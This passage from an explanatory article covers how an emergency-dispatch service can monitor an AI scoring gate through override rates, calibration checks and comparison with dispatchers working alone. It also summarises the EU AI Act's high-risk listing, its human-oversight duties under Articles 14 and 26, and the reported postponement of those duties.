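| Overrides are rising | A fault has appeared, or dispatchers have lost trust | Read the recorded reasons, and suspend the gate if they point to a fault |
| Many overrides to hold turn out to be real events | Dispatchers are rejecting good alerts | Restrict those overrides and keep the gate running |
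| Many overrides to send turn out to be real events | The gate is missing something that dispatchers can see | Stop the gate from holding cases of that kind |
| One group or place has more misses | The evidence or the calibration is worse there | Suspend the gate for that group or place |

To check calibration, the service can keep comparing the sum of the scores with the number of real events, both at each site and for scores near the threshold. If a quarter's scores add up to 25 but there were 40 real events, the difference is unlikely to be chance and the service should investigate it.

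The two kinds of override need separate success rates. If 40% of the cases that dispatchers send against the score at the 10 km site are real, far above the 6% break-even rate, the dispatchers are doing well but the gate is giving low scores to cases that people can easily recognise. A combined rate would hide this problem.

Strict limits on many measures will cause needless suspensions. A service that watches 20 measures a month, each with a 5% chance of a false signal, should expect about one false signal every month. It can start an investigation after a small deviation and suspend the gate only after a larger one. Some faults justify immediate suspension, such as a dead data feed or an unannounced change to the model.

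The gate should be compared with dispatchers working alone, not with a perfect gate. A gate that misses 20% of real events should stay on if dispatchers alone would miss 30% with a similar number of false alarms. Their performance before the launch may not reflect how well they would do now, because they may have lost skill since. Regular shifts without the score keep them in practice and show how well they currently work alone.

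### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats emergency dispatch as a high-risk use. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to set their priority. It also includes systems that triage emergency patients. Prompts like Seattle's would appear to be covered if a European service used them. A gate that sends a repair crew would not, although a separate entry covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

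The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
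- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The article requires that a dispatcher can override the gate, but it sets no measure of whether dispatchers' overrides improve the decisions.

Article 26 requires the service that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The service must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an audit that relies on hospital registers, which may take longer to show which held cases were real.
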